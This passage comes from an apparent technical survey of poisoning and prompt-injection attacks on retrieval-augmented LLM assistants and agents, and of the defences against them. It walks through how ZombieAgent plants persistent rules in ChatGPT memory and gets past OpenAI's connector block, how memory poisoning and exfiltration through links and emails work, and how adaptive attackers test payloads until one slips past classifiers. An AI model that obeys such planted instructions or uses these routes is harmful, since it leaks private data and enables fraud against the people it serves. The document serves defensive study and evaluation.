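Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar across patients, so harmless records about other patients outrank the malicious ones.

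Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper fall on medical records. They started with an empty memory, then added six harmless records, two of them about the victim. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved:

| Harmless records | Attack questions | Records retrieved | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B |
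|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

In the last row, the memory apparently held ten records, so the agent would have read all of them, including the malicious ones. The ASR was still well below the 62% and 53% for an empty memory. Correct examples therefore seem to protect the agent both by keeping malicious records out of the context and by giving the model a better example to follow when malicious records get in.

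The test by Sunil and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the attack would be very hard in a hospital with millions of records. They used one pair of patients, sent only two to four attack questions, and ranked records by edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another) instead of by embeddings. In their published example, the shortened question still contains the claim about the moved data, so it never becomes the innocent question that MINJA relies on for ranking. The total number of records probably matters less than the number that resemble the victim's question, so an attacker could pick a patient nobody has asked about yet.

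The rise in attack success rate with more retrieved records is consistent with *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which found that storing and retrieving memories more aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning. Some other results depend on unusual memory designs. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the academic attack Zombie Agents works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so a memory that removes duplicates would stop it.

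### ZombieAgent

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. MINJA and Morris II work only if their text resembles a later question or email. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, which targets ChatGPT and is different from the similarly named attack, applies the attacker's rules before every answer, whatever the user asks. Radware's account doesn't mention similarity search.

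The attack starts when a user shares a file containing hidden instructions with ChatGPT. The instructions make ChatGPT save two rules in its memory. The first is to read an email from the attacker with a certain subject line whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information that the user shares. The rules still apply in new chats because they are stored in ChatGPT's memory.

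OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking the memory feature in any chat that had used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the mailbox. The researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that works without sending any data out of the system.

In this design, deleting the file has no effect once the rules are in memory. Deleting the email removes the instructions the rules depend on, but the attacker could presumably send another email with the same subject and different instructions.

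Radware also described a way to spread the attack. ChatGPT sends addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which emails the same instructions to those people. Unlike Morris II, this method needs the attacker's server to keep running, so shutting down the server would stop the spread.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January. In its timeline, Radware reports a "100% success rate" for an improved version, but doesn't say how many attempts that covers. Radware sells protection for AI agents, but it says the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd reproduced the flaw.

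### The same injection with and without tools

Suppose the heating company tries two versions of its assistant with the same model and index. Both retrieve the fraudster's chunk, which contains a hidden claim that the supplier's refund account has changed.

| Permission | Read-only assistant | Agent | What can happen if the model follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the drive, mail and tickets | Yes | Yes | The clerk sees a false account number |
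| Save ticket summaries | No | Yes | Later clerks see it too |
| Email as the clerk | No | Yes | Other branches get the number from a colleague they trust |
| Edit supplier records | No | Yes | Staff who never use the assistant pay the wrong account |
| Pay refunds of up to €500 | No | Yes | Money leaves before anyone reads an answer |

Suppose the planted text reaches the model and changes its output in 54% of cases. If a clerk checks the number against the supplier's record and catches the error four times out of five, the read-only version would lead to a wrong payment in about 11% of cases, compared with 54% for an agent that pays by itself.

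Removing the agent's payment permission wouldn't restore the old level of safety. If the agent can still edit supplier records, it can put the false number there too, and a clerk who checks the number against those records would then confirm it.

Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person can recognise what is wrong. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts emails for a user to review, edit or discard. It finds that an outside sender can still extract private information from the user's mailbox.

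In the mail experiment by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o sent phishing links far more often than it gave the attacker's false answer, although the search always returned the planted email. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the user's request also changed. In the phishing test, the user had already asked the assistant to write and send an email, so the injection only had to add something to it. Changing an action the user wants may be easier than overriding the answer to a question.

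*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how an injection affects a tool-using agent's later work. The agents completed 155 sequences of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some as long as 60 tasks. The attacker's only action was to add text to a single tool result, such as an email the agent read. Each agent used one of five open-source memory systems, which saved information after each task and retrieved some of it before the next. An attack counted as successful only if the agent pursued the attacker's goal in a later task, when the injected text could reach it only through memory.

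They report both the share of sequences with at least one such success and the share of later tasks affected. If the attack works once in each of ten sequences, and each sequence has ten later tasks, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%. The share of sequences matters more to a fraudster who needs one payment, while the share of tasks matters more to someone who wants a copy of every invoice.

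All five memory systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised attack success by about 2–31%. The systems store different things, including extracted facts, linked notes and graphs, and some follow links as well as comparing embeddings, so a test of one system is weak evidence about another.

In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories moved 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's target in ten agents without defences. Memories from tool results or other agents did more damage than those from users.

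### Cleaning up

After an incident, the heating company has to find everything the planted chunk influenced. It should first stop the assistant from saving summaries and using tools, because otherwise a clerk who asks about refunds during the clean-up could create another copy.

If the system logs which chunks were in the context for each answer, administrators can trace the contamination forwards. They start with the set $S_0$ of chunks from the PDF and repeat

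$$S_{i+1}=S_i\cup\{\text{items saved from an answer whose context included something in }S_i\}$$

until the set stops growing. It will include some harmless items, since the model may have ignored the planted chunk, so someone has to review them. Traceback methods, which work backwards from a wrong answer to the passages responsible, can help to find the starting point.

Without such logs, administrators can search for the account number, but this finds only exact copies. Yang and colleagues also look for memories that reword the injected text or keep only part of it. They call it persistence when the original poisoned entry stays in memory, and propagation when later writes create new poisoned entries. Deleting the original entry does not stop propagation. MINJA's records are harder to find because the stored question is harmless and the agent wrote the reasoning itself.

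| What to find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The PDF, the email it came with and any copies | Delete them at the source, or the connector may ingest them again |
| Chunks, embeddings and graph links | Delete all of them, then rebuild the affected part of the index |
| Cached search results and open conversations | Clear or close them |
| Ticket summaries and agent memories | Delete or correct them, then embed the corrected text |
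| Emails the assistant sent | Warn the recipients, whose own assistants may have stored them |
| Edited records and payments | Restore the old values from the audit log and contact the bank |

Restoring the whole index from a backup made before the PDF arrived is simpler, but it loses every legitimate document and ticket added since. It also leaves sent emails and edited supplier records as they are.

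Researchers have studied clean-up much less than attack. *MemAudit* (2026) notes that earlier defences for agent memory try to prevent harm but don't identify which memories caused it. The 310 test cases in *MemSecBench* (2026) follow a malicious memory from when the agent stores it, through a verified effect outside the agent, to an attempt to remove it selectively.

Before the company turns the assistant's tools back on, staff should repeat the clerks' original questions in several wordings and check that the false number no longer appears. They should also call the supplier to confirm the correct number, using a phone number from before the fraud, because the assistant may have changed the contact details too.

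## Which defences break which step of a chain?

Most defences for RAG systems act on a single step of an attack. A filter may remove a planted passage, a trained model may ignore an injected instruction, or a browser may block an image from loading. Each defence helps only against attacks that need the step it blocks.

Suppose the planted document in the refund fraud against the heating company gives a false account number but contains no command, while the one in the payroll theft contains a command for the model to put payroll figures into a link. A detector that looks for commands might stop the payroll theft, but neither it nor a browser that blocks outside links would stop the refund fraud. Comparing the retrieved passages with each other might expose the false account number, but only if the search also returns the true one.

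### Checks at ingestion

The search can't return a document that isn't in the index, so a connector could refuse files from unknown senders. A less drastic option is to index everything but consider the source when ranking results. Tran and colleagues' survey describes RAGRank, which adds a measure of the source's authority to the retrieval score. This assumes that a trusted source sends trustworthy text. A fraudster who took over the pump supplier's mailbox would get the supplier's high authority score. The method would also give honest new suppliers a low score at first.

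Ingestion software can also delete text that a human reader wouldn't see. Tran and colleagues cite work that does this for web pages. Deleting hidden text would remove the white-on-white text in OWASP's résumé example, but not a false account number in ordinary black type. A strict rule would also delete useful invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

VectorPin, the signature scheme proposed alongside VectorSmuggle, protects the embeddings themselves. When the system creates an embedding, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source text and another of the embedding. It adds the name of the embedding model and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the record and tell whether the signature was forged, the embedding or source text was changed, or the model was substituted. None of the seven vector stores in Wanger's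 survey had such a check built in.

Wanger presents detection as a property of VectorPin's design, not as a test result, which is reasonable because changing an embedding changes its hash. But VectorSmuggle's main attacker is an insider who can write to the ingestion pipeline. If the insider alters an embedding before the system signs it, the signature will be valid for the altered version. VectorPin stops this insider only if a service outside the insider's control creates each embedding and signs it immediately. Wanger acknowledges that the scheme requires trusted ingestion and a well-guarded key. Compression may also be a problem, because many databases compress embeddings to save memory. A signature over the original numbers presumably won't match a compressed copy, so the database would have to keep the originals as well.

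VectorPin has no effect on a planted PDF, which gets a valid signature like any other document. It also doesn't stop a thief from inverting stolen embeddings, because a signature doesn't hide the data it covers.

### Filters on the retrieved passages

Several defences remove suspicious passages after the search, before they reach the model. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses K-means clustering, which sorts embeddings into a chosen number of groups, here two, by assigning each to the nearest group centre. This works if the passages an attacker writes for the same question resemble each other enough to form an unusually tight group. A single planted passage can survive this stage, because the filter avoids deleting clean text by leaving alone any group that contains one malicious passage alongside a clean one. TrustRAG then compares the documents with information the model learned in training, which may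 help with widely known facts, such as the height of a mountain, but not with private details, such as a supplier's account number.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also assumes that poisoned documents cluster tightly, but applies this assumption to the whole collection before selecting the top-k. In a company archive, legitimate documents can look alike too. Ten yearly versions of a returns form might cluster more tightly than two false statements that a language model has worded differently.

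The InceptionRAG paper compares five other filters under the same conditions. In each test, the attacker planted two passages and the search returned ten. The table shows ASRs on NQ with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The plain injection is an instruction to give the false answer, while InceptionRAG splits its false claim between two documents.

| Filter | What it treats as suspicious | Plain injection | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
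|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.3% | 32.3% | 88.0% |
| AVFilter | A passage that takes an unusual share of the model's attention | 9.2% | 16.7% | 72.3% |
| FilterRAG | A passage crowded with words from the question | 0.3% | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| MIS | Passages that contradict the largest consistent group | 31.0% | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| RAGForensics | A passage that a language model judges likely to cause a wrong answer | 0.1% | 9.2% | 48.0% |
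| RAGDefender | Passages that closely resemble each other | 20.1% | 1.0% | 28.9% |

AVFilter measures how much attention the model pays to each passage. If the variance is above a threshold, it removes the passage with the most attention, then repeats the process. This assumes that a planted passage draws unusually high attention. InceptionRAG splits its attack across two documents, which may be why the filter has so little effect on it.

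The other results also follow from what each filter checks for. MIS checks for contradictions, but an instruction doesn't contradict any fact, and the plain injection still succeeded in 31% of cases. On MS MARCO, MIS reduced PoisonedRAG's ASR only from 51.3% to 49.6%. RAGDefender did best against PoisonedRAG on NQ, where the attacker had planted two passages with the same false answer. If an attacker plants only one passage, RAGDefender has no matching pair to detect.

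InceptionRAG had an advantage in this comparison because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues again allowed it up to 25 attempts per question. When a filter such as AVFilter blocked one attempt, InceptionRAG could search for a pair of tags that got through. The last column therefore shows how these filters perform against an attacker who can keep trying. PoisonedRAG and the plain injection might also have done better with repeated attempts. The comparison reports only attack rates, so it doesn't show how many legitimate passages each filter removed or how often it spoiled the answers to ordinary questions.

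### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) has the model answer the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers without trying to identify the planted passage. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the heating company's search returns ten passages about pump returns, one of them planted. The planted passage has pushed out the lowest-ranked honest one, so nine honest passages remain. Six of them give thirty days, one gives fourteen because it comes from an old price list, and two produce "I don't know". The attacker can raise fourteen days from one vote to two, or add one vote for ninety, but thirty still wins. In general, if the leading honest answer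 has $v_1$ votes, the runner-up has $v_2$ and the attacker controls k′ passages, the result is safe when

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

This is a certificate, a proof that the answer to this question stays the same whatever the attacker writes. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. An ordinary test shows only that the tested attacks failed.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "thirty days" and "you have a month" mean nearly the same. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

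$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues separate the keywords that will survive whatever the attacker does from those that the attacker could push over the threshold. They run the model on every possible combination and check that each one gives a correct answer.

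A second method combines the answers token by token. For each possible next token, RobustRAG adds up the probabilities the model assigns it when reading each passage alone. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For long answers, if the top token's total isn't far enough above the runner-up's, RobustRAG uses the token the model would choose without any documents.

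Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several question sets, with ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage. The table gives some results for the keyword method. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without attack, ordinary RAG | Accuracy without attack, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy | ASR of injection, before and after | ASR of false facts, before and after |
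|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% | 38% | 66%, 15% | 80%, 15% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% | 97%, 12% | 76%, 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, NQ | 57% | 56% | 31% | 93%, 10% | 38%, 9% |

RobustRAG's certified accuracy of 38% counts only the questions where it gives the right answer and can prove that every possible planted passage would fail. The other 62% isn't the attack success rate, because it includes questions that RobustRAG gets wrong without any attack and questions that it answers correctly without such a proof. The results also show that one mechanism can work against both false facts and injected instructions, as most of the filters did on NQ. The models are old by 2026, but the logic of the vote doesn't depend on their age.

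The method relies on useful genuine passages outnumbering the malicious ones. Google often returns several pages that answer a question about the news, but the heating company may have only one document that gives a supplier's refund account. If the search returns that document and a planted one, and the other eight passages produce "I don't know", then n is 2 and the threshold is 0.4. Both account numbers pass, and the model must choose between them. With these settings, the threshold removes a keyword found only in a single planted passage only if at least six of the ten passages yield an answer. When Xiang and colleagues let the attacker control five passages out of ten, the certified accuracy fell to zero, as they had expected.

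RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG and did worse on long answers. When Llama 2 wrote short biographies, the keyword method lowered the quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100, but the token-by-token method only to 70.6. Putting several passages in each group can improve ordinary answers, but it leaves fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one.

Answering from each document separately also helps against InceptionRAG, because the model never reads the attack's two documents together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, called HODOR, which takes the majority answer. The filters in the earlier table mostly remove some documents and give the model the rest together, whereas HODOR keeps every document. HODOR lowered the ASR on all the datasets and models they tested.

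RobustRAG also prevents the model from combining honest documents. Accuracy fell markedly on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage. Suppose one document says which supplier made a pump and another gives that supplier's return period. The technician's question needs both, so HODOR would probably return "I don't know" or a guess. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but they leave this for future work.

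Separation might also hinder the payroll theft. If the model reads the planted instruction in one call and the payroll figures in another, it has no figures to put into a link when it follows the instruction. This would hold only if the calls had no tools and no shared conversation history. Xiang and colleagues measured wrong answers, not data theft, so the certificate does not cover secrecy.

### Separating instructions from data

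Other defences work after the planted passage has reached the model, and try to make the model treat it as information rather than instructions. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, sends the user's instructions and the outside data through separate channels. DefensiveTokens adds special tokens to the prompt to help the model recognise where trusted text ends. Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of injected text, or train it for one task so that it is less likely to follow other instructions.

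All of these defences depend on the model keeping to the boundary when it meets wording unlike anything in its training. They also address only commands. A document that says "refunds now go to account 4471" is data, and a model that handles data correctly will use it. Training on bad documents addresses false facts more directly. Tran and colleagues describe methods that train a model on irrelevant, contradictory or false passages so that it learns to rely on retrieved text more selectively. For a company's private facts, though, the model may have no source other than the retrieved text.

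Injection classifiers inspect text before the model acts on it. Some check the wording. Others, such as TaskTracker, compare the model's internal state before and after it reads a document, and flag the document if it seems to have changed the task. These don't depend on a list of suspicious phrases, but they require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

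Classifiers can also be too strict. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) cites work on "over-defence", in which a detector reacts to trigger words in harmless text. The heating company's manuals are full of commands such as "ignore the warning light during the first minute". Blocking these would make the assistant useless to technicians, so the detector has to distinguish commands meant for a technician from those meant for the model. The attackers in EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar attack used this ambiguity to get past the vendors' classifiers.

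### Controlling the exits

If the model follows an instruction to steal data, the data still has to reach the attacker. An application can refuse to load images whose addresses the model has written, and it can show links as plain text. It can also build links itself from the identifiers of retrieved documents, so the model never writes an address.

The evidence for these controls comes mainly from attacks on products, where partial versions of them failed. A list of approved domains didn't stop EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because a service on an approved domain fetched the attacker's address. A safer rule would approve individual services according to what they do with an address. The control also has to act before the browser receives any part of the answer, since SearchLeak worked while Copilot was still writing.

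Exit controls depend on a complete list of exits. Emails, shared files and support tickets are exits if an outsider can read them, as the calendar event was in the Gemini attack. Blocking images inconveniences users a little, but stopping the assistant from sending emails or updating customers' tickets inconveniences them much more. None of these controls affects the refund fraud, because its harm comes from information entering the company.

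### Limiting what planted text can change

CaMeL changes the architecture so that planted text can't choose the assistant's actions. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a protected model plans the steps and a restricted model extracts information from untrusted documents. Suppose the technician writes, "Find the return period for this pump and email it to me." The system might then work as follows:

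1. The protected model reads only the request and writes a plan to search for the return period, extract it and email it to the technician.
2. The search returns several chunks, including one with a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.
3. The restricted model reads the chunks and returns a value, such as "thirty days". It has no tools.
4. The system puts the value into the email and sends it to the technician.

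The hidden instruction can't add a step because the protected model never reads it, so this defence relies less on detecting malicious text than a classifier does. The restricted model may still treat the planted chunk as true or follow its instructions, but it can only return a wrong value.

A wrong value can be enough for fraud. If the plan is to pay a refund to the account named in the supplier's latest email, and a fraudster supplied that account number, the assistant will follow the plan correctly and pay the fraudster. The company would need a further rule, for example that the assistant can't pay an account named in an email until someone has confirmed the number by phone. Planning in advance also makes some ordinary requests difficult. If an employee writes "do what the customer asks in this email", the steps depend on the untrusted text, so the protected model can't write the full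 plan without reading that text.

A simpler architectural rule comes from Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can be used to steal data, and removing any one of them prevents that theft. The heating company could do this in several ways:

| Part removed | What the company would do | What it would lose |
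|---|---|---|
| Private data | Let the assistant for supplier emails search only public manuals and price lists | Answers that combine an email with internal records |
| Untrusted content | Let the payroll assistant read only documents that finance has written | Answers from outside mail or the web |
| A way out | Show answers as plain text, with no outside links, emails or shared records | Automatic replies and updates |

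The separation rule is attractive when detectors are unreliable because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. But untrusted text can still reach private data if one assistant stores it where another will read it. For example, the assistant for supplier emails might save a summary to the ticket archive, which the payroll assistant later searches. The separation therefore has to cover stored memories and the order in which an assistant uses its tools, which ZombieAgent exploited in ChatGPT.

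The trifecta concerns data theft. Blocking the route by which data leaves would not stop the refund fraud, which needs only untrusted content and a clerk who believes the answer. It also would not stop a planted document from making the assistant refuse questions, which needs only the untrusted content.

### Tracing the text behind a wrong answer

Some traceback methods run before the user sees an answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. It measures how strongly a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability of the stock phrase "Yes, the answer is:".

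$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\|_2$$

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring common words and words from the question, and keeps any phrase that recurs in enough documents. It then repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of y. If influential words still recur, it raises an alarm. The phrase is often the attacker's false answer, which administrators can then search for.

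Chen, Chen and colleagues tested TRACE mainly on PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages and five retrieved. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of attacks and falsely flagged about 13% of clean questions. They report that it was faster than RAGForensics and usually detected more attacks. On NQ with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, TRACE detected 99% in 1.2 seconds, compared with 96% in 9 seconds for RAGForensics. But they ran this comparison at TRACE's most sensitive setting and list no false-alarm rates with it, so TRACE's lead in detection is hard to interpret.

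Even TRACE's sensitive setting requires a phrase to recur in three documents, so an attacker who plants one or two passages would usually stay below the threshold. TRACE also raised false alarms in 39% of tests on 17 questions for which at least three legitimate passages supported the right answer. RobustRAG works best when legitimate passages agree, so a company that used TRACE to screen passages for RobustRAG might discard the ones RobustRAG relies on.

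RAGCharacter, the method in *Needle-in-RAG*, starts after someone reports a wrong answer. It requires a log of the documents, the chunk boundaries and the exact text in the prompt. It hides a suspicious span, leaves the surrounding text in place and runs the model again. If hiding "account 4471" makes the false answer disappear, that span was probably responsible. Administrators can then remove that line and keep the rest of the chunk, which may contain correct return terms that technicians need. The method doesn't use the model's internals, so it also works with rented models.

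Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on two question sets, five kinds of poisoning and six models. They report that it had the best balance in their benchmark between finding the responsible text and flagging too much. Duplicates could still cause difficulties, because hiding one copy may change nothing while another remains. If the PDF and a ticket summary both contain the false account number, investigators would have to hide both at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of suspicious spans. InceptionRAG should be easier to trace, since hiding either of its documents breaks the false inference.

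If traceback begins with a complaint about the first wrong payment, it doesn't prevent that payment. It helps by finding the sources before the assistant repeats them and showing which saved answers need checking.

### Tests against combined and adaptive attacks

The experiments described here rarely tested a defence against more than one kind of attack at a time. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against injected instructions and against false facts, but separately. TRACE's main tests used only PoisonedRAG. The five filters and HODOR were tested against an attack split across documents, but every part entered through the collection. None of these tests combined planted passages with an altered query, as PIDP-Attack does.

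RobustRAG would probably be weak against PIDP-Attack. Its certificate covers an attacker who knows the question but cannot change it. PIDP-Attack adds a suffix to the question, and every separate model call would receive that suffix, so splitting up the passages would no longer contain the damage. On MS MARCO, PIDP-Attack also planted about four of the five passages in the context, which would give the attacker a majority. Preventing the change to the question, for example by removing the compromised browser plugin, would help more than improving RobustRAG's vote.

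*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers and found that data-poisoning attacks were the largest category at 28.4%, while general defence frameworks made up 14.9%. It concluded that researchers are still mostly identifying ways to attack RAG systems and have done less to bring the defences together. This may help explain why so few defences have been tested against a whole attack chain.

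A more basic problem is that many tests use attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the defence. They did far worse than in their original evaluations, and the paper concludes that stronger adaptive attacks bypass them. A low ASR against a fixed list of injections is therefore weak evidence that a classifier or trained model will stop a determined attacker.

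Detection is still useful. A classifier that stops copied attacks reduces the number that reach the model, and a criminal who can't test attempts against the target will find it harder to adapt. But defences that don't have to recognise the attack deserve more weight. RobustRAG's certificate holds against adaptive attackers as long as they control few enough passages and can't change the question. An assistant with no way to send data out can't leak payroll figures, however persuasive the instruction is. These guarantees are narrow, but their conditions are easier to check than a claim that a detector will recognise future attacks.

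The table shows which steps each defence affects. "Stops" means that the defence blocks the step while its stated condition holds. "Untested" means untested in the experiments described above. Some entries, particularly those for ingestion, exits and architecture, are based on the defence's design rather than a controlled test.

| Defence | Stops | Weakens | No effect on | Untested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
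| Source checks | – | Planting by unknown senders | Planting through a trusted account | Full chains |
| Hidden-text removal | – | Planting of invisible text | Visible false facts and instructions | Full chains |
| VectorPin | Use of embeddings altered after signing | – | Planted documents; inversion of stolen embeddings | Insider attacks in a working deployment |
| Clustering (TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG) | – | Delivery of several similar planted passages | A lone planted passage, in TrustRAG's clustering stage | Altered query plus planted passages |
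| AVFilter | – | Delivery of injections and false facts; InceptionRAG only slightly | Data leaving after an injection succeeds | Altered query plus planted passages |
| RobustRAG | Wrong answers to certified questions, within the limit on planted passages | False facts and injections on other questions | Planting itself | Altered queries; data theft |
| HODOR | – | False conclusions drawn from two documents | Planting itself | Altered queries; data theft |
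| Instruction–data separation and training | – | Obedience to planted commands | False facts without commands | Most retrieval-based chains |
| Injection classifiers | – | Delivery of recognisable commands | False facts without commands | Most retrieval-based chains |
| Exit controls | Theft through the exits they cover | – | False answers; exits missing from the list | Adaptive attacks in controlled tests |
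| CaMeL | New actions chosen by planted text | – | False values within a planned action | Poisoned retrieval |
| Removing part of the trifecta | Data theft, while the separation holds | – | False facts and refusals | Long use with shared memory |
| TRACE | – | Delivery of a false answer repeated in several passages | Most attacks with one or two planted passages | Altered query plus planted passages |
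| RAGCharacter | – | Survival of planted text after a report | The first wrong answer | Copies in tickets and agent memory |

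## How should the risk of a whole chain be estimated?

If the heating company installed a classifier and restricted links, its managers would still want to know how likely the payroll theft is. Each defence lowers the chance that one step succeeds, but the theft needs every step to succeed, so the estimate must cover the whole chain, from the fraudster's email to the request that carries the figures out.

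### A product of conditional probabilities

The theft has five steps, and its probability is

$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{theft})={}&P(\text{planted})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{planted})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved})\\&\times P(\text{data in reach}\mid\text{obeyed})\times P(\text{exit open}\mid\text{data in reach})\end{aligned}$$

The formula is exact if each factor comes from cases in which all the earlier steps succeeded. Scores from separate tests of the components rarely meet that condition.

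For example, suppose payroll figures are in the model's context for 10% of the finance manager's questions, and the search returns the planted email for 10% of them. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both are in the context for the same question. But if the fraudster wrote the email about payroll, the same questions may bring up both, in which case the chance is 10%. If the email is about annual leave, the two may never be in the context together.

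Combining figures from different experiments can also make the estimate wrong. PoisonedRAG's ASR already includes retrieval, so multiplying it by a retrieval rate would count retrieval twice. If the retrieval rate comes from one planted text and the obedience rate from another, there may be no single text that achieves both. A classifier also changes which injections reach the model. Those that get past it tend to look like ordinary requests, and the model may obey them more often than the average injection.

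Most systems offer an attacker more than one route. If the routes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$P(\text{any route})=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding through an image and an independent 3% chance of succeeding through an outgoing email, the chance that at least one route works is 4.9%. It would be 3% if the image route worked only when the email route did, and 5% if the two never worked on the same occasion. Closing the email route wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk to 2%, because the attacker could put more effort into the image route.

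### The same 0.75% can mean 5%, 78% or near certainty

Suppose the fraudster's email is already in the index and there is always some private data in reach, so those two factors are 1. The search returns the email for 30% of queries, the model obeys it 5% of the time, and the exit is open 50% of the time:

$$0.30\times0.05\times0.50=0.0075$$

That is 0.75% per query, which sounds small. If the company's staff ask 200 queries and each is an independent trial, the chance of at least one theft is

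$$1-(1-0.0075)^{200}\approx 78\%$$

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. The 5% might instead mean that one payload (the planted instruction) in twenty works every time and the others never do. The fraudster's payload would then have a 5% chance of working, and more queries would not raise that chance.

| What the averages conceal | Chance of a theft in 200 queries |
|---|---|
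| Every step is a fresh, independent trial at each query | 78% |
| Half of companies always have the exit open, the others never | 48% |
| 5% of payloads always work, the others never | 5% |
| As in the row above, but the attacker tests payloads first | Almost 100% |

If an attacker can test payloads beforehand, perhaps on their own subscription to the same product, the 5% chance that a payload works drops out of the estimate. Testing 59 payloads gives a 95% chance of finding one that works. With that payload, each query has a 15% chance of causing a theft, and twenty queries give a 96% chance of at least one.

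Testers who try many payloads once each would measure an obedience rate of about 5% whether every run has an independent 5% chance of success or 5% of the payloads always succeed and the rest never do. Repeating each payload distinguishes the two cases. Suppose testers put 100 payloads directly into the prompt, 20 times each. Both cases should produce about 100 successes in the 2,000 runs, but about 64 payloads would succeed at least once in the first case and only five in the second.

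Real payloads probably fall somewhere between the two, since InceptionRAG succeeded much more often when it could choose among variations of its wording.

The distinction matters even more to a vendor whose customers all use the same model. If a fraudster sends one untested payload to 1,000 of those customers, the independent case leads to thefts at about 780 of them. In the fixed case, there is a 95% chance of no thefts and a 5% chance of thefts at nearly every company. One company may tolerate a 5% risk, but the vendor has to plan for nearly all its customers losing data in the same week.

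### Two detectors with one blind spot

Dependence between safeguards causes a similar error. Suppose the heating company runs two injection detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second detector adds no protection.

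A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose 8% of test attacks read like ordinary requests to a colleague, as the EchoLeak email did, and neither of two detectors ever catches those. Each detector also misses about 2% of the remaining attacks, independently of the other. Each then misses about 10% of all test attacks, and slightly more than 8% get past both. These rates are averages over the test attacks, so they don't apply to a fraudster who knows about the weakness and writes only the kind of attack that both detectors always miss.

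Combining different kinds of safeguards should help, because a rule that blocks outside images doesn't depend on how the email is worded. But different safeguards can fail together if they share a configuration. If the company exempts known suppliers from both the classifier and the link filter, a fraudster who takes over the pump supplier's mailbox gets past both. If a permission label is wrong, every check that relies on it fails.

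Even two detectors that fail independently only delay an attacker who can keep trying. If 1% of randomly varied attacks get past both, about 300 variations give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. At 10%, about 30 are enough.

### Testing the steps and the whole chain

The company needs tests of each step to find out where attacks fail, and tests of the full chain to find out whether the steps depend on each other. For the payroll theft, testers could measure the steps like this:

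| Step | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Send the email from an outside account | Whether its chunks appear in the index, and for how long |
| Retrieved | Ask questions that staff have really asked, in several wordings | Whether a planted chunk is in the final prompt, after reranking and permission checks |
| Obeyed | Put the chunk directly into the prompt, many times | Whether the output follows the instruction |
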